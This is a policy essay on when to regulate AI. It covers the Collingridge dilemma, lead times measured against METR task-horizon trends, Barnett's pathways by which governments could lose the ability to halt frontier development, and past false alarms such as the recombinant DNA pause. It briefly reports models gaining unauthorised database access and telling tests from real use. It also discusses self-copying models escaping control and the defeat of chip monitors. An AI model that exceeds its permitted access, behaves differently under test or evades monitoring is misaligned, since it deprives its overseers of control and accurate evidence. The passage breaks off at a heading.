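# When to Regulate AI: Finding the Point to Act Without Stifling Useful Innovation

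## Why it is hard to time AI regulation

AI regulation is the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Most disputes about it concern what the rules should say, such as what a developer must disclose, which uses to forbid, and who pays when a system does damage. When the rules should come into force is a separate and in some ways harder question. If legislators write them early, they have to guess what the technology will do and whom it will hurt. They will know more if they wait, but by then the harm may have happened, or so many people may depend on the technology that changing it would cost more than anyone will pay.

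### An old problem

The difficulty of timing regulation is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can still change its course easily, but nobody can foresee its social effects well enough to say what should change. Once the effects are plain, the technology is already part of factories, jobs and habits. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on this later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

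Legislators in 1910, for example, could not have written a sensible rule against smog from cars, because nobody knew how it formed. By the time Haagen-Smit discovered in Los Angeles in the 1950s that car emissions produce smog, millions of people owned cars and whole industries depended on them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes much of the difficulty of regulating late to such constituencies, which form around a technology in use and resist control of it.

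The same article argues that the dilemma is real but often less disabling than it sounds. Sometimes a new technology poses a familiar risk, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation carry risks that are hard to calculate, but competent organisations run them, and engineers can build several layers of precaution into the equipment and the training. Public funders can suspend risky research, as the United States government did with experiments that sought to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. Rules that lag behind often catch up, as they did with polluting cars, but the article counts this as success only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible.

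AI does not fit these favourable cases well. The article classes it as a weakly defined technology, meaning that its name covers many different activities, so a rule for "AI" can easily restrict the wrong ones. Building a leading system from scratch looks more like nuclear power. It costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it, and a regulator can find them.

Lawyers have a related worry about speed, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the *pacing problem*: "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts. He argues that, as a result, obsolete rules still govern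 some problems while others have no meaningful oversight. This differs from Collingridge's point, which is about knowing what to put in a law, and solving one problem would not necessarily solve the other.

The mismatch is extreme with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis prepared with help from more than 100 experts, observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The gap is even wider in the United States. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported at the end of November that federal legislation had largely stalled, though the change of control in Congress in January may revive it.

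### The technology in question

The argument over timing centres on *general-purpose AI*, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can perform many kinds of task, from summarising documents to writing code. A *model* is the trained program, and its *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Because "most capable" is awkward to put in a statute, laws define frontier models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. People write these totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is ten million billion billion.

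Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, which does not directly show what the model can do. Developers and outside testers therefore run *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do, including things its developer would not want it to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. But Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release results do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

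How developers release a model also matters. Some sell access but keep the model's weights private. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the *open-weight* model, run it privately and alter it. This greatly benefits researchers and poorer institutions, but the developer can never recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as creating files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents. It does this with little or no human oversight, so people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

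*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do the next round. In its full form, the process would need no human researchers. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that this could bring enormous good in science and medicine but might also raise the risk of humans losing control of AI. If AI research speeds itself up in this way, a legislature that expected to have years to act may have only months.

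AI is advancing faster in late 2026 than it was a year or two earlier. The best outside evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its central estimate, set out in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment also concludes that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic says its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Some dangers that had been hypothetical have also occurred. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised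 access to outside databases. Some researchers distrust the companies' warnings. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology on a "hype train" and described the suspicion that such talk is business strategy. METR's estimate partly answers that suspicion, since METR does not sell models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret what they saw. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

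### Acting on thin evidence

Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting early can entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious damage.

Evidence about AI's effects comes slowly for several reasons. Effects on jobs, crime or people's judgement show only after many people have used a system for some time. Developers know what went into training and what went wrong in internal tests, but they keep much of it private. New capabilities sometimes surprise even the people who built the model. Collingridge described ignorance about a technology as an early problem that passes with experience. AI is harder in one respect, because experience with this year's models may be of little help in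 understanding next year's, so the period of ignorance keeps starting again.

The first edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), worded the risk of early action slightly differently: measures taken on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". An ineffective rule fails to reduce a real danger, while an unnecessary one addresses a danger that never existed. Setting ineffective rules aside for now, there are four possible outcomes, because a government can act or wait and the danger can be real or not.

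| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The government acts** | The rule prevents or reduces the harm | *False alarm*: society pays for the rule and gives up some benefits for nothing |
| **The government waits** | *Miss*: the harm occurs, perhaps beyond repair | People keep the full benefits and lose no safety |

A government deciding when to regulate AI can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Regulating at every rumour would avoid misses but cause more false alarms, and never regulating would do the reverse. Only better evidence can reduce both errors, and it takes time to gather.

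A badly aimed rule can produce both errors in the table at once. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was the worry in 2023 and 2024, when a law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important sources of risk. It can also be hard to tell afterwards which outcome occurred. If a government acts and nothing bad happens, the rule may have worked or the danger may never have existed, and the rule's opponents will say the latter. The harm from a false alarm is also harder to see than the harm from a miss, because it tends to be the loss of something that never came about, such as a medicine nobody developed.

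Regulating too late can be harder to undo than regulating too early, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A legislature can in principle repeal a mistaken rule, although rules gain defenders and may outlast their purpose. This difference is the strongest reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it applies only to irreversible harms, and a cautious regulator will be tempted to treat every harm as irreversible.

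People often ask whether AI has reached a *tipping point*, a term with two meanings in this debate. It can mean a stage after which a change in AI or its use speeds up or can no longer be easily undone. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model would be such a stage, and full recursive self-improvement might be another. It can also mean the moment when the case for a rule outweighs the rule's cost.

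Amodei gives a clear instance of a change in the argument. In 2023 and 2024, in his account, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so Anthropic supported laws that required disclosure and little more. By mid-2026 he thought the balance had shifted. The company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he called for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block a release. Nothing irreversible had to happen for him to change his view. The evidence had changed, and with it the likely value of a binding rule. (He runs a company that such a rule would bind, and readers may discount his judgement in either direction.)

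"Tipping point" is a better name for the irreversible event in the technology, which can occur whether or not any legislator notices, than for the point at which a rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The second is a judgement, and reasonable people will date it differently. The order of the two matters most. Ordinary lawmaking can cope if the case for a rule becomes convincing several years before the tipping point, but if the irreversible event is itself the convincing evidence, even a well-written law will come too late. Because a law needs time to pass and more time to take effect, the last useful moment to begin is some time before the tipping point.

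### Three ways to time a rule

One answer is to set a *trigger* in advance, an observable condition that brings a rule into force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal with the same title as Amodei's essay, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. With this sort of trigger, companies know beforehand whether the rule applies to them, and small firms are exempt. But lawmakers have to choose the condition before they know which condition matters. A trigger can also respond to signs of danger. The *International AI Safety Report* describes early-warning systems that bring in precautions when new evidence of risk appears, and schemes that require developers to supply evidence of safety before releasing a model.

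A legislature can instead pass a rule that it expects to change. *Adaptive regulation* sets a procedure for revising the rules as evidence comes in, so that no single number has to be right for long. Collingridge favoured decisions that people could later correct, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses developers' disclosures to inform any later rules. An obvious objection, in line with Marchant's work, is that revision helps only if the institution can notice a change and respond before the next one, and legislatures and agencies have a poor record at that.

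The remaining approach is a *pace limit*, a cap on how fast companies develop or deploy AI that applies continuously, without waiting for a warning sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing capability growth so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation, including speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under a pace limit, nobody has to recognise the tipping point as it arrives. But the limit delays useful developments along with dangerous ones from its first day, whether or not the danger is real.

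## Working out when action would be too late

Whether a government is too late depends on what it wants to do. A rule that makes developers publish their test results would work nearly as well in three years as it would today, but a limit on training would stop working once someone could train a dangerous model on chips that no inspector knew about. Each intervention has a *point of no return*, the last moment when it would still work. To estimate that moment, a government has to identify the event that would defeat the intervention, estimate when it will happen, and subtract the time the government needs to act.

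### What governments could lose

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists events of this kind. It considers the possibility that major governments decide further frontier development is too dangerous, and then find that they can no longer stop it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The paper assumes that states would stop development by banning training runs above a set amount of compute, moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, restricting research that undermines the limit, and inspecting one another. People could go on using existing models. The scheme targets training because it is much easier to detect than the use of existing models. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

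Barnett describes fifteen pathways by which governments could lose this option and rates how far each could be undone. Most of the warning signs below are inferred from the mechanisms in the paper.

| Pathway | What governments would lose | What they could observe beforehand | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread too widely | The ability to find enough chips to police training | Chip counts by country, smuggling cases, sales to small buyers | With difficulty |
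| Chip production spreads | A short list of factories where inspectors can count new chips | Exports of chipmaking machines, new factories | With difficulty |
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Trust that chips are doing only permitted work | Results when experts try to break the monitors | Yes |
| Developers train models across many small sites | The link between a dangerous model and a large, visible data centre | Published methods, heavy data traffic between sites | With difficulty |
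| Algorithms become more efficient | The gap between what a dangerous model needs and what a small site can supply | The compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Almost impossible |
| A new kind of AI appears, or models gain a lot from running longer | The connection between training compute and danger | Little for a new kind; test scores at longer running times | Almost impossible |
| Limits on research fail | The means of holding back efficiency gains | Researchers moving to states that refuse inspection | With difficulty |
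| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | The option of controlling training alone | Capability evaluations, developers' internal data | Almost impossible |
| Such a model leaks or its developer releases it | Knowledge of who holds copies | Release plans, weak security | Almost impossible |
| A self-sustaining dangerous model gets loose | The ability to switch it off | Tests of whether models can copy themselves and obtain computers | Almost impossible |
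| Society comes to depend on AI | Public consent to restraint | Use by firms, armies and households | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain influence | Politicians willing to oppose them | Lobbying and campaign spending | Yes |
| States refuse inspection | Assurance that rivals have stopped too | Responses to smaller requests for information | Yes |
| Violators face no credible penalty | A reason for states to comply | Whether leaders commit to penalties in advance | Yes |
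| Power shifts between states, or war breaks out | The chance to build an agreement around the United States and China | The number of countries with leading developers | With difficulty |

Chips are the easiest of these to watch. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would know where to start. But if the total number of chips grows quickly, there may be enough untracked chips for a dangerous training run, even if they remain a small share of the total.

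Efficiency gains weaken a limit on training even if no chips are moved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If a dangerous model now takes 1,000 times as much compute as an unmonitored site can supply, that margin would last a little over six years at the slow rate and about 20 months at the fast rate. A government could track the decline by measuring each year how much compute developers need to reach the same score, but the estimates vary so widely that the date when the margin would run out remains very uncertain.

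Even if a developer never releases a dangerous model and deletes its weights, it may be unable to prove to another state that no copy remains. Ordinary training spreads many copies over many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Without it, governments would have to monitor everyone who might be running the model, a much larger task than monitoring training.

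Automating AI research would weaken several controls at once. Limits on research are plausible today partly because few people can advance the frontier, so a government might keep track of them and interview them about their work. If AI systems did the research, progress would no longer depend on those few people. The systems could also find more efficient algorithms just by running, with no large training run for an inspector to detect. Barnett adds that companies may be especially tempted to build such systems, because the danger is less obvious than with a model that can do harm directly. The best warning signs, such as how much of a company's research its models now do, are inside the companies.

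### Whether uncertainty is a reason to act early

Barnett admits that these pathways have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to tell whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. The paper recommends acting early and preserving the option, since clearer signals may come too late.

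Uncertainty about where the point of no return lies is not enough to justify acting early. It could be next year, twenty years away or already past, and if it is past, early action would achieve nothing. Barnett's argument also depends on two premises, that the loss would be permanent and that acting now is cheap. The paper rates five of the fifteen losses as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing chip monitors, requiring reports from developers, and opening talks between the United States and China. None of these measures halts development. If the danger never materialised, they would have cost governments some money and firms some chip sales, so the advice to take them now is reasonable. The argument does not support an early halt, which would be expensive from the first day.

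Even the less burdensome measures have drawbacks. Barnett wants governments to consider requiring new chips to report their location at all times, and to limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. Some of these buyers will have good reasons to want their own chips. Anyone who thinks governments will never need to stop frontier development will also see little value in keeping that option. Barnett points out, however, that much of the same monitoring would help a government that wanted only to slow or steer development.

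A more serious weakness is that the recommendations do not address the most permanent losses. None of them would slow algorithmic progress or prevent a company from training a dangerous model. Barnett accepts that restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research, but leaves the scope of those limits to other work. Tracking chips would help governments act faster once they had decided to, but it would do little to postpone the date by which they had to decide, except where the spread of chips is itself the problem.

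### Costs that multiply and rules that stay

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make a more general case for acting early. They treat AI as a complex system, whose behaviour is hard to predict from its many parts because the parts interact. Many products rely on the same model, so a defect in it can appear in all of them at once. The outputs of today's models enter the training data of later ones. If AI helps run a water system or a stock market, a failure there can spread to other systems that depend on it.

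In such conditions, they argue, the costs of delay are often "multiplicative" while the costs of early intervention are often "linear and additive". Suppose the number of connected systems a flaw has reached doubles each month, and a safeguard against it costs a fixed sum each month. After ten months, the flaw has reached about 1,000 times as many systems, but the safeguard has cost only ten times its monthly price.

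Kolt and colleagues compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which helps far more before the disease has spread than after. The case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves, because by the time the evidence is good, the measure no longer works. They therefore want regulators to accept incomplete evidence. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If the interim results show a dangerous capability, a regulator might tighten safety standards before the final results arrive.

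The argument is sound for harms that spread, and it is limited to risks that grow quickly and could threaten whole systems. It relies largely on the comparison with pandemics because it includes no measurements of the harm that delay has caused in AI. Many AI harms do not spread this way. If a regulator takes a year longer to stop a biased hiring program, the result is one more year of the same harm to the people it screens. Early action can also cause harm that multiplies. If a rule delays a research tool that would have sped up later discoveries, society loses those discoveries too. The difference between the harm from waiting and the harm from acting early is greatest for an inexpensive safeguard on a widely connected system, and much smaller for a broad limit on development.

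Premature rules also become entrenched. Once large companies have paid to comply, they may want to keep a rule that their smaller rivals cannot afford, and the officials who enforce it will rarely ask to abolish it. A government can end a lockdown with an announcement, but repealing a statute takes more legislation, so even a small yearly cost may last for decades. Kolt and colleagues themselves expect the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, although it lets officials update some important provisions. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was issued. The order had little chance to become entrenched, but its revocation also shows how easily a government can remove a rule when the danger it addresses may be real.

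Entrenchment is therefore a strong objection to writing detailed technical duties into a statute early. It is a weaker objection to early powers to collect information or intervene, because these do not commit a government to one theory of what the danger will be. A legislature can also give such powers an expiry date.

### Counting back from the loss

The *lead time* is the time from the first warning to a working intervention. Suppose, for illustration, that officials need 3 months to detect a dangerous change, the legislature needs 18 months to pass a statute, and a new agency needs 12 months to hire staff and start enforcing it. The lead time is then 33 months. In the earlier example, where efficiency gains used up a 1,000-fold margin, enforcement would begin more than three years before the limit failed at the slow rate, but about a year after it failed at the fast rate.

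Efficiency is only one measure of how far AI might move in 33 months. A better-known one is the *time horizon* used by METR, the evaluation organisation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff time skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then give the same tasks to AI agents. They fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an even chance of success. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended, and it doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person can do in that time. An agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, failed every attempt at around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours.

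METR (2026) reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR replaced in November. The two figures probably differ because growth has been faster in recent years. The article describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially in the new version of the plot.

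Growth over the lead time is a factor of 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time). With a 33-month lead time and a four-month doubling time, that is 2^8.25, or about 300. The lead time can also be calculated using the time a real law took. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. If 39 months replaces the 18 in the example and the other two steps stay the same, the lead time is 54 months.

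| Case | Lead time | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative statute | 33 months | about 300-fold | about 26-fold |
| Same steps with the AI Act's 39 months | 54 months | about 11,600-fold | about 210-fold |
| Standing power, already in law and staffed | 4 months | 2-fold | about 1.5-fold |

Suppose a legislature wants its rule to be working by the time AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a legislature on the illustrative statute's timeline would have to start when models could do tasks of about half an hour. If the law took as long as the AI Act, it would have to start when they could do tasks of less than a minute. Few legislators would vote for a strict law on that evidence, and with good reason, since many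 things could stop the trend before AI reached month-long tasks. A government with a standing power could wait until models could do 80-hour tasks. A longer lead time means a government must act on earlier and weaker evidence, which raises the risk of a false alarm.

### How much weight the trend can bear

The largest figures in the table are not forecasts. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used until November. Multiplying 16 hours by 11,600 gives a task that would take one person more than ninety working years, and nobody has a test for that. Measurements are weak even for much shorter tasks. In its January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

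Outside checks support the rate of growth more than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, this would move any given date by about five months. Small errors in the doubling time have large effects over a long lead time. If the true figure is up to 10% above or below four months, growth could be anywhere from about 180-fold to 570-fold, instead of 300-fold.

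Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so the objection applies more to past growth than to growth from today's longer horizons.

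A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, giving lawmakers about 20 extra months at the faster rate, which is still less than the 33-month lead time. But Naam also finds the gap widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. Slower growth would help lawmakers more than any fixed gap, since it would shrink every figure in the table.

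METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Its tasks now include work that calls for judgement, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The four-month doubling therefore applies best to work that a computer can check, such as code. This is some comfort to a regulator worried about fully automated research, which also depends on choosing good questions, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

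### Shortening the lead time

A legislature cannot control how fast task lengths double, but it can do most of the preparation before the warning comes. In the illustrative case, passing the statute and staffing the agency take 30 of the 33 months. A government can do both before it knows whether it will need them, so that the agency only has to detect the danger and use its power. The drawback is that, unlike a government improvising an emergency power after a disaster, legislators must decide what the agency may do before they know what it will face. A narrow power may not fit the danger, and officials may misuse a broad one.

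Once the power exists, most of the remaining delay is in detection, and the assumption of three months may be optimistic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, even with unusually good access to the company's private data. A government that had promised to act within four months of the crossing and waited for the review would have had little more than a week left.

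Public information would not have closed the gap. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up at all, apart from one jump. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models. Anthropic justified its redactions from METR's assessment by saying the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing such details might bring the danger sooner, but the redactions leave governments without the evidence they would most need. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid the problem, if the regulator could keep them secret.

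In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously instead of relying on occasional expert panels, which they considered too slow. They argued that regular measurement would let governments intervene earlier and often more lightly, and that without it, policymakers would be caught by surprise and pass hurried, imprecise laws. Their model was the American standards institute NIST, which had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But they wanted governments to test products that any customer could buy, and specifically did not propose privileged access to companies' internal work. That limit was sensible for facial recognition, but it would miss the automation of AI research, which happens inside a company before there is any product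 to test.

Barnett goes further, proposing mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Another option Barnett proposes is to station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. These inspectors could see a new model months before the public did, but they would still need time to test it. METR reports that a single time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

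## Estimating the cost of acting too early

Preparing early shortens the lead time, but it also means a government will sometimes prepare for a danger that never comes. How much this matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does. There is little direct evidence on this for advanced AI, so most of the evidence below comes from older technologies. The closest parallel is a pause that biologists imposed on themselves in 1974.

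### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making *recombinant DNA*. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire genes from a cancer-causing virus, or genes for a toxin, and then escape. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), one kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to work out guidelines. It called an international meeting for early the next year, so a review of the pause was planned from the start.

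About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They had little data, and as Fredrickson points out, the experiments they had stopped were the ones that could have shown whether the danger was real. So they matched precautions to the suspected hazard. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories, and researchers would use weakened microbes that could not survive outside the lab. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and four or five people opposed the final statement. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in 1976.

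The pause lasted about seven months. The guidelines delayed research for longer, because they prohibited some experiments and restricted others to high-security laboratories, which were scarce. The NIH did not loosen the guidelines substantially until the end of 1978, although scientists at a 1977 meeting had already dismissed one of the main fears, that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ. Together, the pause and the guidelines probably set research back by two or three years at most.

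By outcome, this was a false alarm. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that scientists had since done millions of these experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Useful products did arrive later than people had hoped in 1975, but Berg and Singer blame the difficulty of the science. (They helped organise Asilomar, and Fredrickson directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, so all three had reason to remember the episode kindly.)

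Even a short delay can do serious harm if the technology turns out to be valuable. Suppose a new technique will eventually save 10,000 lives a year. Delaying the whole programme by two years would then lead to about 20,000 deaths that the technique could have prevented, even if it had little value at the time of the pause. Genetic engineering went on to produce hormones and vaccines, but neither Fredrickson nor Berg and Singer estimate how much harm the delay did to patients.

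The rules were reversible largely because they were guidelines rather than a statute. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines included a provision for amendment, and the NIH could enforce them by withholding money, since it funded the vast majority of the work. Congress debated restrictive legislation but never passed it, so officials could relax the rules without a new law, though they took two and a half years to begin doing so. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, but rules for products lasted longer. Berg and Singer complain that agencies were still holding genetically engineered plants to stricter standards than conventionally bred ones, whose genetic changes are less well known.

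Frontier AI developers, like the biologists, are few and know one another, which would help them agree to a pause. But the biologists mostly depended on one public funder and had almost no products to sell. AI companies have investors, paying customers and foreign rivals, and no single body can cut off their money. Once the biologists had shown that a weakened bacterium could not survive in the gut, they could rely on that result for later experiments with the same strain. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor, so officials might never get evidence clear enough to persuade them to lift the rules.

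### Counting false alarms

One episode cannot show how often precaution proves unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner (2013) tried to count the unnecessary cases. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in the European Environment Agency report *Late lessons from early warnings* and extends *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile a list of 88 health and environmental scares that someone had said led to needless regulation.

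They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. They defined high confidence as a probability of 67% to 95%. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. Only four cases qualified. Adding up the verdicts in their full list gives this breakdown:

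| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

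Hansen and Tickner judged four of 88 alleged false alarms (less than 5%) to be genuine and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their list cannot support so broad a conclusion. Most of the cases came from four works that catalogued supposed scares, so the result shows how often those writers' complaints met Hansen and Tickner's standard. Estimating how often precautionary rules are unnecessary would require a representative sample of the rules themselves. For example, the NIH guidelines of 1976 seem to fit the definition of a false alarm, but they are not on the list.

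The result also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. If all 32 were harmless, the share of false alarms would rise to 41%. The share is one in eight if we count only the risks judged real and the confirmed false alarms. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the original article used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. The later list still counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American food regulators class it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that some of their judgements are subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. In their favour, industry representatives were invited to submit examples of needless precaution for the agency's first *Late lessons* report and supplied no suitable ones, though they had every reason to.

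A count also gives every case the same weight. Some critics blame fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island for stopping the construction of American nuclear plants and leaving the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders had already fallen for financial reasons, and that accidents and radioactive waste are real risks. But if the critics are even partly right, the loss from that one case could exceed the loss from dozens of needless warning labels. The definition also excludes rules that are far too strict for a danger that is real but small, and many proposed AI rules, if they turn out to be mistakes, will be of that kind.

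The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do when a government acts on a large scale. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they had 107 reported cases, including six deaths. The pandemic never came. The government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

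One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The director of the Center for Disease Control and some colleagues considered this but thought distribution would take too long. Their worry was reasonable, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the large outbreaks began. The best way to avoid an expensive false alarm was therefore to speed up distribution, so that the government could wait and still vaccinate people in time. Similarly, an AI regulator that could put rules into effect quickly could wait longer before deciding whether to act.

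Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms do less lasting damage than misses because regulators can catch them quickly. That was true of swine flu, where the mistake was plain within a year, but not of food irradiation. In 1968 American officials withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after studies found harm in animals. They gave no further approvals until the 1980s, and by then consumers were reluctant to buy irradiated food. The damage was limited because producers could control germs in other ways, such as better hygiene. Blocking an AI system will likewise do less damage if people have a good substitute, such as last year's model, and more if the system is the only one that can do something valuable.

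The study's low count is a poor guide to how often AI rules will prove unnecessary. Toxicologists can feed a sweetener to animals and eventually settle whether it causes cancer in people, but showing that a future AI system would not have escaped human control is much harder. Even if rules against that danger were needless, the question could remain unsettled for decades under Hansen and Tickner's standard.

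### What a privacy law did to apps

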